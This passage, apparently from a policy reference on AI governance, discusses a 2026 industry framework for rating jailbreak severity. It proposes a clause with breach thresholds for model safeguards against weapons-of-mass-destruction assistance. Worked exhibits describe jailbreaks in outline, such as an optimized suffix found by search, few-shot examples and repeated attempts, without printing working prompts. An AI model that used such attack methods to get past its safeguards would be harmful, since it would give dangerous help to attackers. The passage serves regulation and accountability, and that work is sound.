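Drafters of a future agreement could settle many of these disputes in advance, but they would need a common way to rate jailbreaks. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that there was no agreed framework for describing jailbreak severity and began drafting one for cyberattacks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Quartz (2026) lists its four criteria: how much capability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easily someone could discover it. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, these criteria produce a rating on a five-level scale.

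The framework's baseline changes over time. IT Brief New Zealand gives the example of a software flaw that would have been very valuable to attackers before its public disclosure. Finding it now counts as no gain because existing scanners and models can find it too. Weapons chemistry needs a similar comparison with what a novice could already find. But the companies drafting the framework sell the models it would rate, so states should check their thresholds before adopting them.

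The following clause is this reference's own proposal. It uses the Common Criteria attack score instead, because evaluators outside the AI industry developed it.

1. No developer may offer a model without safeguards that keep it from giving a novice substantial help with a weapon of mass destruction.
2. An accuser may use any input, including an optimized one, but must test the version and safeguards that ordinary users meet and hand over a complete record. Help that the input supplied does not count.
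3. A developer is in breach if an attack worth 9 points or fewer obtains such help, in one attempt per held-out request, at a rate whose 95% Wilson interval lies entirely above 5%. Adjudicators score the attack as of the date of the alleged breach. If the input was already public, they score the effort of copying it.
4. If an attack within that ceiling makes the model comply but does not meet the test in paragraph 3, the developer has 30 days from notice to show that fresh inputs made by the same method fail on 400 new requests in a row. A developer that misses the deadline is in breach.
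5. Good-faith testing is not a breach. If a developer finds and reports a failure before anyone else does, it has the period in paragraph 4 to correct it, whatever the success rate.
6. A developer may withhold its weights, but must offer another reliable way to check any disputed fact. If it does not, the adjudicator may decide that fact against it.

Exhibit C puts the laboratory in breach because it scores 1 point and the lower end of its interval is 7.0%. If the chemists had confirmed only 9 of the 12 successes, the success rate would be 9%, the lower end would be 4.8%, and the laboratory would have 30 days to correct the failure. State A could guard against this by testing more requests. With the same success rate on 400 requests, the lower end would be 6.6%.

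Exhibit B scores 5 points, but paragraph 2 requires State A to show first that the help did not come from the examples. If a rerun without the examples obtains substantial help on at least 10 of 100 requests, the laboratory is in breach. Until then, the laboratory has to correct the failure.

If the search took six days, Exhibit A scores 9 points, which is just within the ceiling, but the lower end of its interval is only 2.8%. The laboratory therefore has to correct the failure, and blocking the exact suffix won't be enough. If the search took ten days, the score is 10 and the laboratory has no duty under the clause unless someone publishes the suffix. Drafters who are more worried about governments than amateurs could raise the ceiling to 24 points.

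Drafters would have to defend the choice of a 5% threshold, because Exhibit A would show a breach at 2% and Exhibit C would no longer show one at 8%. The limit of one attempt per request is just as important, because real attackers can try again. If each attempt with the suffix in Exhibit A has an independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts per request would obtain help on about 46 of the 100 requests, and the laboratory would be in breach. If the suffix instead works reliably on the same six requests and never on the others, ten attempts would still obtain help on only six. Allowing more attempts would catch more weak safeguards, but would also move the rule closer to one that every developer breaks.
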